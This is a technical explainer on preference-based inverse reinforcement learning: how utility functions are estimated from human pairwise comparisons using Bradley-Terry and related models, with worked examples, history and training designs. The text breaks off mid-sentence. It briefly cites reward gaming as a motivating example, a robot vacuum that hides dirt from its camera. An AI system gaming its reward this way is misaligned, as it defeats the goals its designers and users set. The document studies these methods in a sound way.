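# Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning: estimating a utility function from human comparisons

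## What is preference-based inverse reinforcement learning?

Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning (PBIRL) is a family of methods for estimating what a person wants from their answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?". For example, the person might watch two clips of a delivery robot. In one, the robot cuts across a lawn and reaches the door in four minutes. In the other, it stays on the pavement and takes six. The person picks the pavement clip and goes on to the next pair. The method assumes that the choices reflect a hidden utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and searches for the function that best explains all the choices together. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two possible movements, asks which is preferable, and uses the answer to revise its estimate of the person's priorities.

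Choices can reveal a quantity that nobody stated. Suppose the person cares only about time and lawns, each minute lowers the score by one point, and crossing a lawn lowers it by L points. The lawn clip then scores −4 − L and the pavement clip −6, so picking the pavement suggests that L is more than 2. If the person then picks the same lawn route over a ten-minute detour, that suggests −4 − L is better than −10, so L is less than 6. Together, the two answers suggest that crossing the lawn is as bad as somewhere between two and six extra minutes. People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so PBIRL treats answers as evidence rather than strict limits. A likelihood model gives the probability of each answer under any candidate utility function, and candidates that make the actual answers probable gain support.

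### The basic concepts

Most of this work describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it is moving, who is nearby), a set of actions (steer, brake, wait) and a table of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not change those probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

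A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. Utility is the number for the whole trajectory, and in most PBIRL it is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, and s and a are the state and action at each step t. Many formulations also include a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The sum links a judgement about a whole clip to a function over single moments. The person says only which clip is better, and the method has to infer which moments made it so.

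### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, but writing the reward function is often hard. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the car alongside, but it must also keep a safe distance from the vehicles in front and behind, and each new consideration needs more tuning. A poorly chosen reward can also lead to behavior the designer didn't want. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

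Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of behaviour, usually from a human expert, and looks for the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Behaviour cloning instead copies the expert's actions directly. Its main weakness, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that small errors lead the robot into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors. A reward function also transfers better to new environments than a policy does. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless even though the goal stays the same.

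Demonstrations have two drawbacks, and both helped to turn researchers towards comparisons.

One problem is that the demonstrator may be bad at the task. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw of existing methods, which typically look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear close to optimal. Such a method would infer that a driver who always brakes too late prefers to brake late. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, note that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, avoided the flaw by modelling an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always,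 which let them treat some of its actions as mistakes. The policies they derived did better than the agent's own, judged by the agent's preferences. This works as long as the mistakes are scattered in roughly the way the model assumes, which is not true of the driver who always brakes late.

The other drawback is computing cost. Suppose an algorithm wants to know how well a candidate reward function R explains an expert's actions. A common assumption is that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

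$$e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}$$

where β says how reliable the expert is and Q* is the total reward to expect from taking that action and behaving optimally ever after. To know what optimal behaviour would earn, the algorithm has to solve the whole planning problem under R. Then it moves to the next candidate and solves it again. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, observe that a single such problem can take hours or days when the input is video, and a proper search needs a very large number of candidates.

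### What comparisons change

Judging how well a task was done is often easier than doing it. Someone who could never steer the delivery robot can still see which of two clips went better, and *PrefO2O* (2026) notes that the person only has to make a relative judgement, not supply precise actions. Comparisons can also help the robot do better than the attempts it learns from. If a person ranks ten clumsy attempts from worst to best, a reward function that explains the ranking has to identify what improved from one attempt to the next, and the robot can then pursue more of it than the best attempt achieved. The 2019 paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues is based on this idea, which assumes that whatever separates bad attempts from mediocre ones also separates mediocre ones from good ones.

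Comparisons also remove the need to plan repeatedly. To test a candidate reward function against a comparison, the algorithm adds up the candidate's rewards along each of the two trajectories and checks which total is higher. For two clips of fifty steps, that takes a hundred evaluations of the reward function and two sums, and the algorithm never has to work out the optimal behaviour. Using comparisons, Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 plausible reward functions for Atari video games in five minutes on a laptop. Some of that speed came from first compressing the game screens into a small set of features and then varying only the weights on those features. An agent that will act on the finished estimate still has to find a good policy for it, but in the 2019 method this means solving one reinforcement learning problem at the end instead of one for every candidate.

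However, a comparison carries very little information. The answer to a two-way question gives at most one bit, whereas a demonstration shows a choice at every step. Palan and colleagues call preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to estimate a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers, and they combine comparisons with demonstrations. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a thesis on robot learning, proposes richer questions, in which people pick the best of several options, rank them all, or say how strongly they prefer their choice. Comparisons can also take a lot of human labour. Brown, Goo and colleagues note that an earlier system for learning Atari games from comparisons needed thousands of labels from a person who supervised the training throughout.

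Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but not perform, and tasks where planning takes a lot of computation. When good demonstrations are easy to collect, there is little reason to discard them.

### Two uses of the name

In the narrow use, PBIRL means learning a reward function from ranked demonstrations. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching robot boats to play capture-the-flag, uses the name this way. Its definition covers demonstrations ranked by a human and demonstrations that come with some other measure of performance. One method the paper builds on produces rankings without a human judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse.

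In its broad sense, the name covers any inference of a utility function from comparisons of behaviours or outcomes, whatever their source. The clips being compared might come from a half-trained robot, a simulator or a random search. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this use when they describe some preference-based methods as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning that uses pairwise comparisons instead of plain trajectories. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses another name for the same task, "preference-based reward modeling", and gives its goal as learning the reward function behind an annotator's answers. This report uses PBIRL in the broad sense from here on, because the calculation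 is the same wherever the trajectories came from.

Researchers have also differed over what people should compare. Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparisons of actions, states and trajectories. To judge which action is better in a given state, a person has to foresee where each would eventually lead. Trajectories are easier to judge because the person can see the outcome, and they are the most common choice, but the algorithm must then work out which steps led to the preference. Comparisons are especially hard to interpret when the trajectories begin in different situations. If one driving clip starts on an empty street and the other in a crowd, the person may be reacting to the street rather than the driving. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises a more basic objection. Preferences should be asymmetric, so that someone who prefers A to B does not also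 prefer B to A. The paper argues that none of the usual objects of comparison guarantees this without extra assumptions, which authors do not always state.

### A utility function or a policy

PBIRL has a close relative, preference-based reinforcement learning. Both start from comparisons, and they differ in what they are meant to produce.

| Method | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function | A policy |
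| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | A reward function |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Comparisons | A policy |
| PBIRL | Comparisons | A utility function |

Wirth and colleagues describe three ways to get from comparisons to a policy. An algorithm can search for a policy directly, favouring those whose behaviour resembles what the person preferred. It can learn to predict which of two actions the person would choose. Or it can estimate a utility function and then optimise a policy for it. Only the third way includes PBIRL. Researchers use the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" loosely, however. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, describe it as learning policies, while *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes it as learning reward functions.

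If only a policy is needed, any utility function that leads to the right policy will do, as Wirth and colleagues say. In the lawn example, a penalty of three minutes for crossing the grass and a penalty of five both send the robot along the pavement when that route takes two extra minutes, so the error is harmless on that street. Where the pavement takes four extra minutes, the robot crosses the lawn under the smaller penalty and stays on the pavement under the larger one. Anyone who wants to apply the estimate to new situations, or to read it as a description of what the person values, therefore needs it to do more than produce one good policy.

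The reward models used in training language models are an application of PBIRL. People compare pairs of texts, and developers use the comparisons to fit a model that scores each text. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray survey its use in summarisation. In one version, the state is the summary so far, each action adds a sentence from the source, and the finished summary is the trajectory. They report that human judgments of summary quality tracked the training signal more closely when it was learned from preferences than when it was ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap. Chatbot developers use the same two stages, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fitting the reward model is PBIRL, and tuning the chatbot to score well on it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Some newer methods learn the policy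 from comparisons without a separate reward model, so they are preference-based reinforcement learning but not PBIRL.

### History

The statistical idea behind PBIRL goes back to at least 1927, when the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" for turning paired comparisons into a scale. He assumed that each object produces an impression that varies around a fixed value from one occasion to the next. People therefore disagree most often about objects whose values are close together, and the rate of disagreement can be used to estimate the distance between them. In the simplest version of his model, if people judge one weight heavier than another 84 per cent of the time, the two values differ by about one standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. Thurstone soon applied the method to attitudes, including views on capital punishment, where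 there is no physical quantity to check the scale against. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most PBIRL now uses, which has much the same structure but replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one.

Decision theorists meanwhile worked on preference elicitation, the problem of finding out which events a person prefers and by how much. They usually assume that the person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Later applications included modelling what customers want. These choices are static, whereas a robot's choices unfold over time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis joined the two subjects in 2011 by treating inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation, with a probability distribution over the agent's possible reward functions. Their data were still observed behaviour rather than answers to questions, and they did not address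 how to choose questions.

Researchers began using explicit comparisons at about the same time. *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) used an early version of the name for a dialogue system method. Annotators rated whole conversations, the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise preferences, and the algorithm estimated a reward function from the pairs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have ignored the ratings and treated every conversation as equally good. *APRIL* (2012) explained the link between the two fields by noting that a reward function over states also defines a utility for whole trajectories.

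In 2017, Wirth and colleagues surveyed these algorithms and complained that the field still lacked a coherent framework. Most of the utility functions were weighted sums of features that a researcher had chosen by hand. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network instead, and were the first to do so according to Abdelkareem and colleagues. They also asked people about short segments rather than whole trajectories, which made each question quicker to answer. Their method could handle robot simulations and Atari games, which were too complicated for hand-picked features. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports that most methods since have kept that formulation and focused on needing fewer answers or training better policies. Taranovic and colleagues have questioned one part of the formulation, because the network learns from judgements about segments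 but the policy relies on its scores for single steps, which can be unreliable even when the totals are right.

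## How is a utility function computed from comparisons?

Researchers compute a utility function from comparisons by looking for the function that makes a person's answers most probable. They choose a general form for the function, collect answers, write down the probability of each answer under the function, and multiply these probabilities. A computer then adjusts the function until the product stops growing.

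### The form of the function

The simplest utility function is a table with one number for each option. A table works for a handful of options, but it has no entry for an option that nobody has compared. This is a problem when the options are robot trajectories, because a robot can always produce a new one.

A weighted sum of features avoids this problem. The researcher picks some measurable properties of a trajectory and lists their totals as Φ(τ). The utility is then

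$$U(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$$

where w holds one weight for each feature, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the delivery robot, the features might be the minutes a trip takes and the number of lawns it crosses. A four-minute trip across one lawn is (4, 1), and a six-minute trip along the pavement is (6, 0). Two weights then settle the utility of every possible trip, including trips that nobody has seen.

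A shared function also connects comparisons that a table would leave separate. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, a table cannot relate A to C. With a weighted sum, both comparisons help estimate the same weights. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that this matters for language models because people compare responses to the same prompt, so the data fall into many unconnected pieces.

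A neural network removes the need to pick features by hand. It takes in a raw observation, such as a game screen, and outputs a reward for that step. The trajectory's utility is the sum of these rewards. However, a neural network has far more parameters to fit. In 2020, Brown and colleagues found a compromise. They first trained a network partly on side tasks that need no human answers, such as working out which action led from one game screen to the next, or how far apart in time two screens were. They then froze everything except the last layer, which left only a weighted sum of 64 learned features to fit.

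### The answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

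Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that splitting ties in this way violates the model's statistical assumptions, though it can work well for someone who only wants the utilities. They also describe a stricter method, which Davidson proposed in 1970, that treats a tie as a third possible outcome, most likely when the two options are equally good.

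### The probability of one answer

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

The probability that a person picks one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. When the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, the person picks the option with higher utility 73% of the time if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 99.3% if it is 5. When the utilities differ, a larger β makes the person more likely to pick the option with higher utility. At β = 0, the probability is always 50%.

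Since β multiplies the gap, doubling β and halving all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore often set β to 1 and let the scale of the utilities vary instead, as Christiano and colleagues in effect did. The calculation needs some rule linking utilities to people's answers, and this formula is easy to work with, though there are good reasons to doubt that people answer as it describes.

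### Multiplying and maximising

If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. The product soon becomes tiny. A thousand answers with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, so programs add logarithms instead. Writing Aᵢ for the option the person chose in answer i and Bᵢ for the one they rejected, the log-likelihood is

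$$\ell(U) = \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A_i) - U(B_i))}}$$

The best-fitting utility function maximises this sum. Machine-learning papers usually minimise the negative of the sum, called the cross-entropy loss.

The usual way to find the maximum is gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that increases the log-likelihood fastest. For a weighted sum of features, a single answer contributes

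$$\beta\,(1 - p)\,(\Phi_A - \Phi_B)$$

to that direction, where p is the probability that the current weights give to the answer the person actually gave. The last bracket moves the weights towards the features of the chosen option and away from those of the rejected one. The factor (1 − p) sets the size of the move. An answer that the current weights already predict with 99% confidence hardly changes them, while a surprising answer changes them a lot.

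In the delivery robot's two comparisons, the person picked the pavement trip (6, 0) over the lawn trip (4, 1), and the lawn trip over a ten-minute detour (10, 0). Both weights start at zero and β is 1, so p is 0.5 for each answer. The first answer contributes 0.5 × (2, −1), or (1, −0.5). Alone, it would raise the weight on minutes, as if the person liked slow deliveries, because the chosen trip was longer. The second answer contributes 0.5 × (−6, 1), or (−3, 0.5). The two contributions add up to (−2, 0). A step one tenth of that size sets the weight on minutes to −0.2 and leaves the weight on lawns at zero.

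With these new weights, p for the first answer falls to 0.40 and p for the second rises to 0.77. The first falls because a person who cared only about time would have chosen the four-minute trip. The next gradient is about (−0.19, −0.37), and the weight on lawns begins to fall as well, because these two features can explain both choices only if crossing a lawn lowers utility.

This procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Here the list is the difference Φ_A − Φ_B. When the utility function is a table, the list has a 1 for the first option, a −1 for the second and zeros everywhere else. Logistic regression usually includes a constant term, which here would represent a tendency to favour whichever option came first. Butler and Whelan describe a version of Bradley-Terry with this term, because tasters can favour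 the first sample and sports teams tend to win at home.

If the utility function is a table or a weighted sum, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable steps will find the maximum if there is one. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, but gradient ascent with backpropagation works well enough in practice. As Fang and colleagues note, the Elo update, which adjusts chess players' ratings after each game, amounts to one gradient step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so beating a much stronger opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

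### Why there is no planning problem

Learning from demonstrations requires working out the optimal behaviour for every candidate reward function. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this step because it compares a trajectory with just the other one shown, so the algorithm only has to add up the rewards along each.

When the utility function is a weighted sum of features, each recording's features need to be added up only once. In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues had 12 recorded games, which made 66 pairs. They computed and stored the 64 feature totals for each recording. Checking a new set of weights then took 12 weighted sums of these totals, one for each recording.

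### A worked example

Suppose a person compares options A, B and C in pairs. The person chooses A over B in 8 of 10 answers and B over C in 7 of 10, but never compares A with C. We set β = 1, and we can fix U(C) at 0 because only differences in utility affect the answers.

With no direct comparison between A and C, each gap depends on just one set of ten answers. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so

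$$U(B) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85, \qquad U(A) - U(B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39$$

which puts U(A) at 2.23 after rounding. The model can now predict a comparison that never took place. The gap between A and C is 2.23, so A should beat C 90% of the time. The odds show why. They are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C, and the model multiplies them to get 28 to 3. Compared with the assumption that all three options are equally good, the fitted utilities make the twenty actual answers about 16 times more probable.

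Gradient ascent reaches the same numbers less directly. When every utility starts at zero, A's expected number of wins is 5 and B's is 10, but A actually won 8 and B won 9. The gradient is actual wins minus expected wins, so A's utility rises at first and B's falls. As A's utility rises, B is expected to beat A less often, so B's expected wins drop below 9 and its utility rises again. The ascent stops when expected and actual wins are equal for every option. Butler and Whelan, citing earlier work by Fienberg, give this as the general condition for the best fit.

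Ten answers per pair give only a rough estimate. If A had beaten B nine times instead of eight, the estimated gap between their utilities would have been 2.20 instead of 1.39.

### When one option always wins

If A beats B in all ten comparisons, no finite utility gap fits best, because every increase in the gap improves the fit. A gap of 1 gives ten straight wins a probability of 4%, a gap of 5 gives 94%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.95%.

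Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates in a table of utilities are finite unless the options can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison with the other. The results within each group don't matter. Butler and Whelan warn that when a fitting program runs until it reaches its step limit, the cause is usually an infinite estimate.

For a weighted sum, the estimate is infinite whenever some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, because doubling those weights makes every answer more probable. In the lawn example, if each minute subtracts one point, any lawn penalty between two and six points predicts both choices, and multiplying all the weights by ten makes both choices more probable. The estimate is therefore infinite for a perfectly consistent person, but may be finite for someone who makes a few mistakes. Fixing the scale solves the problem here. If the researcher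 sets the penalty for a minute to exactly one point and β to 1, the best estimate of the lawn penalty is 4, halfway between the two limits.

The general remedy is to prefer small utilities unless the answers give a reason for large ones. Bayesians do this with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that expresses what seemed plausible before any answers came in. Suppose the prior for the gap between A and B is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the algorithm now maximises

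$$\ell(d) - \frac{d^2}{2 \cdot 2^2}$$

where d is the gap. Ten wins out of ten then give a gap of 2.65, so the model expects A to win 93% of future comparisons. A hundred out of a hundred give a gap of about 4.5, or 99%. The prior pulls in every other estimate too, and the gap for eight wins out of ten shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21.

Non-Bayesian statisticians use the same formula and call the extra term a ridge or L2 penalty. Another option is to add invented answers to the data, which Fang and colleagues explain is equivalent to using a different kind of prior. Adding one invented win for each side turns ten wins out of ten into eleven out of twelve, and the gap becomes 2.40.

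Regularization matters even more for neural networks, because a large network can fit almost any set of answers, including the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues used an L2 penalty and adjusted its strength to keep the loss on answers held out of training between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. All these methods produce a single best estimate of the utility function. Others keep the whole posterior distribution, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

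### Rankings of several options

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \succ \dots \succ A_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\beta U(A_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{\beta U(A_l)}}$$

For two options, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With the utilities from the worked example, A comes first 74% of the time, and B then beats C 70% of the time, so the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 52%. The probability of the reverse ranking is under 2%. If people name only their favourite, the first factor alone gives the probability of their choice. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses this formula for language models, with a learned reward function scoring several responses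 to the same prompt.

Many researchers instead break a ranking into pairs and use the two-way formula. This is convenient, but the pairs are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has to put A above C, so the third pair adds no new judgement. The 66 pairs from ranking 12 Atari recordings therefore contain less information than 66 separate answers would, and a calculation that treats them as separate will overstate how certain the estimated utilities are.

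### From segments to single moments

People judge whole segments, but an agent learning a policy usually needs a reward for each step. The fitting procedure provides these rewards because it treats a segment's utility as the sum of its step rewards. Each answer raises the rewards of steps in the chosen segment and lowers those in the rejected one, and steps that appear in both cancel out. If "pavement, pavement, door" beats "pavement, lawn, door", the reward for pavement rises, the reward for lawn falls and the reward for door doesn't change. When many steps differ, one answer can't show which of them mattered, but over hundreds of varied comparisons, the steps that people like appear more often in the chosen segments.

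Comparisons can't show how much each of two things affects utility if the two always occur together. Suppose every route in the data crosses both a gate and a lawn or neither, and crossing both lowers utility by four points. The probability of every answer is the same whether the lawn accounts for all four points, the gate does, or they share them. An L2 penalty assigns two points to each because that minimizes the sum of squares, but the equal split isn't evidence of what the person prefers. A robot trained on the result would avoid gates that have no lawn behind them.

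Because step rewards can be unreliable in this way, Taranovic and colleagues avoid using them to train the policy. They score whole recorded segments and train the policy to imitate them, giving each segment a weight proportional to

$$e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where A(τ) is the segment's score. If λ is very small, the policy learns from only a few top segments, and if it is very large, the policy copies good and bad segments alike. The method deliberately keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which makes it safer when the scores are poor but also limits how far the policy can improve on the recordings in one round.

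Shorter segments narrow down which moment affected the person's choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which collected preferences over full trajectories, suggests that some of the noise in its results came from the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps. But very short segments waste the person's time. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

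Crowley and colleagues, whose robot boats play capture-the-flag, point out that short segments are also risky in long tasks because two of them may show different parts of the task, such as attacking and defending, and comparing those makes little sense. They compare full games instead, keeping only a sample of the frames to save computation. To recover some of the lost detail about single moments, they add two conditions: the reward should change smoothly over time, and the last moment of a winning game should score higher than the first moment of any game.

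Scoring a segment by the sum of its step rewards is also an assumption. *SP3O* (2026) observes that the sum is convenient for fitting step rewards, but that people may prefer one segment over another because it ends closer to the goal, even when both have the same total reward.

### A fixed set of comparisons or a loop

Training can follow two plans. In the first, researchers collect all the comparisons, fit the reward function once, and then train a policy on it, so nobody has to supervise the policy's training. T-REX (Brown et al., 2019) works this way. For simulated walking robots, the researchers started with 9 to 40 ranked runs of 1,000 steps each. They drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces from these runs and labeled the piece from the higher-ranked run as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can contain a bad stretch, but the method gets thousands of training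 examples from a few rankings.

D-REX, a later method in the same family, deals with one source of wrong labels. Even a good robot has achieved little early in a run, so comparing its first steps with the last steps of a bad run could train the reward function to rate starting above nearly finishing. D-REX therefore only uses pairs in which the piece from the better run starts at the same time as the other piece or later. Crowley and colleagues object that this assumes steady progress. In a game against an opponent, a player can end up worse off than at the start, and a reward function trained on such pairs has trouble representing that decline.

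In the second plan, asking, fitting and policy training go on together. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the current reward estimate.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward network trains on all the answers collected so far.

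The first questions come from an agent that acts at random. After that, the number of questions per step falls by about half each time the agent's total number of steps doubles. The reward changes while the agent learns from it, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that handle such changes well. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, because comparisons alone do not fix the zero point.

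The main argument for the loop is that a better policy reaches situations that the early comparisons never covered. Christiano and colleagues tested this by asking for comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training. But the early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so the experiment shows only that comparisons of poor play can be insufficient. The ranked runs in T-REX came from several stages of a robot's training, so they included examples of improvement. A fixed set of comparisons can work if it covers a wide range of behaviour, but the researcher can't use it to correct the reward function when the policy moves beyond that range.

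As the policy improves in this loop, its attempts start to look alike, and people find it harder to say which is better. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) train several policies at once to keep the questions varied. One policy maximises the estimated reward. Each of the others also gets a bonus for behaving in a recognisably different way, as long as its estimated reward stays above a set fraction of the first policy's. The person then compares segments from different policies.

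Both plans use the same fitting step, so software can switch between them easily. The *Preference Comparisons* documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from human behaviour, describes a loop that collects a tenth of its comparisons before training starts. These early comparisons are meant to reduce the risk that the agent settles into a bad policy while the reward network is still untrained. Replacing the learning agent with a store of recorded trajectories turns the loop into the fixed plan. By default, a program with access to the true reward answers the comparisons, which is useful for testing the code but doesn't show how real people would answer.

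## What does the likelihood model assume about the person answering?

The likelihood model is a theory of how people's utilities produce their answers. PBIRL uses it to interpret every answer, so the same answers give different utilities under a different theory. A program that answers comparisons from a known reward function does exactly what its programmer specified, but a person may misread a clip, press the wrong key, or have a different idea of what "better" means.

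Suppose a person picks A over B in eight of ten answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated gap between their utilities is 1.39 if β is 1, and 0.69 if β is 2. If the researcher assumes instead that people press the wrong key 20% of the time, however easy the question, the answers suggest that A is better but not by how much. If the researcher assumes that people never make mistakes, no utility function can explain the answers.

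These theories disagree about how often people make mistakes. A likelihood model also has to specify what people judge when they watch a clip. The usual assumption that they add up the rewards in it fits real answers rather poorly.

### The shape of the noise

In Thurstone's model, the person picks whichever option makes the better impression at the time. If these impressions vary according to a normal curve, then

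$$P(A \succ B) = F\left(\frac{U(A) - U(B)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The Bradley-Terry model comes from the same story with a different curve. If each impression varies according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the difference between two impressions follows the logistic curve.

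The table compares the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models with a constant-error-rate model and a noiseless model. Utility is scaled so that, when two options differ by one unit, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both predict that the person picks the better one 80% of the time.

| Gap in utility | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Constant 20% error rate | Noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
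| 2 units | 94.1% | 95.4% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 units | 99.6% | 99.96% | 80% | 100% |

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone make almost the same predictions on hard questions. A researcher would need more than a thousand answers to pairs exactly two units apart to tell which model was right. The models differ more on easy questions: at a gap of four units, Bradley-Terry predicts one mistake in 257 answers and Thurstone predicts about one in 2,600. A single mistake on an easy question therefore distorts the estimate more under Thurstone's model.

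A constant error rate suits mistakes that have nothing to do with the options, such as lapses of attention. Under this model, the best utility function is the one that agrees with the most answers, and a slip on an easy question counts no more than a slip on a hard one. But we can no longer infer the size of a gap in utility from the frequency of mistakes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined this model with Bradley-Terry. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time and follow Bradley-Terry otherwise, so the probability of picking the worse option never falls below 5%.

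*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives an example of how much a few badly fitting answers can matter. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer that the current weights get badly wrong keeps pulling on them at full strength. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* replaces the usual loss with one that levels off when the prediction is very wrong:

$$1 - y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(U(A) - U(B))\big)$$

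where y is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. As α grows, minimising this loss comes down to agreeing with as many answers as possible, just as with a constant error rate.

One test of both losses used 1,429 pairs of drives from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with the faster lap always labelled as better. Only one weight could vary, the reward for progress along the track. The usual loss gave a weight of 0.5, because the pairs it got wrong cancelled out the pairs it got right. The new loss gave 7.0, and agents trained with that weight lapped the circuit in 271 seconds on average instead of 278. Because the labels came from lap times, the errors were due to a reward function too simple to explain every pair, not to human error. In a simpler moon-landing game, where a person labelled the pairs, the new loss led to successful landings 70% of the time and the usual one 50%, but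 the difference was not statistically significant.

Noiseless answers would be less informative in one way, because the Bradley-Terry model relies on the rate of mistakes to measure how far apart two options are in utility.

All four models give each option a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for text, instead gives each response a distribution of possible ratings. The probability of preferring response A to response B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution with the same spread.

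The extra freedom matters when people disagree. Suppose half of all readers rate a joke 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 1, while everyone rates one plain reply 5 and another 6. The joke beats each plain reply half the time, so Bradley-Terry would have to give all three the same utility. But the second plain reply always beats the first, so its utility must be higher. Distributions of ratings can represent all these results. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but many of those used different underlying language models, so the noise assumption may not account for the whole gain.

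### How reliable is the person?

The choice of the rationality parameter β matters only when something fixes the scale of the utilities, such as a prior, a limited list of candidate reward functions, or a decision to count each minute as one point.

To estimate β, a researcher can ask questions with known answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), told people which reward function to use, collected their answers, and chose the β that made those answers most probable. If two options differ by two points under the known function and a person picks the better one 70% of the time, for example, the estimate is

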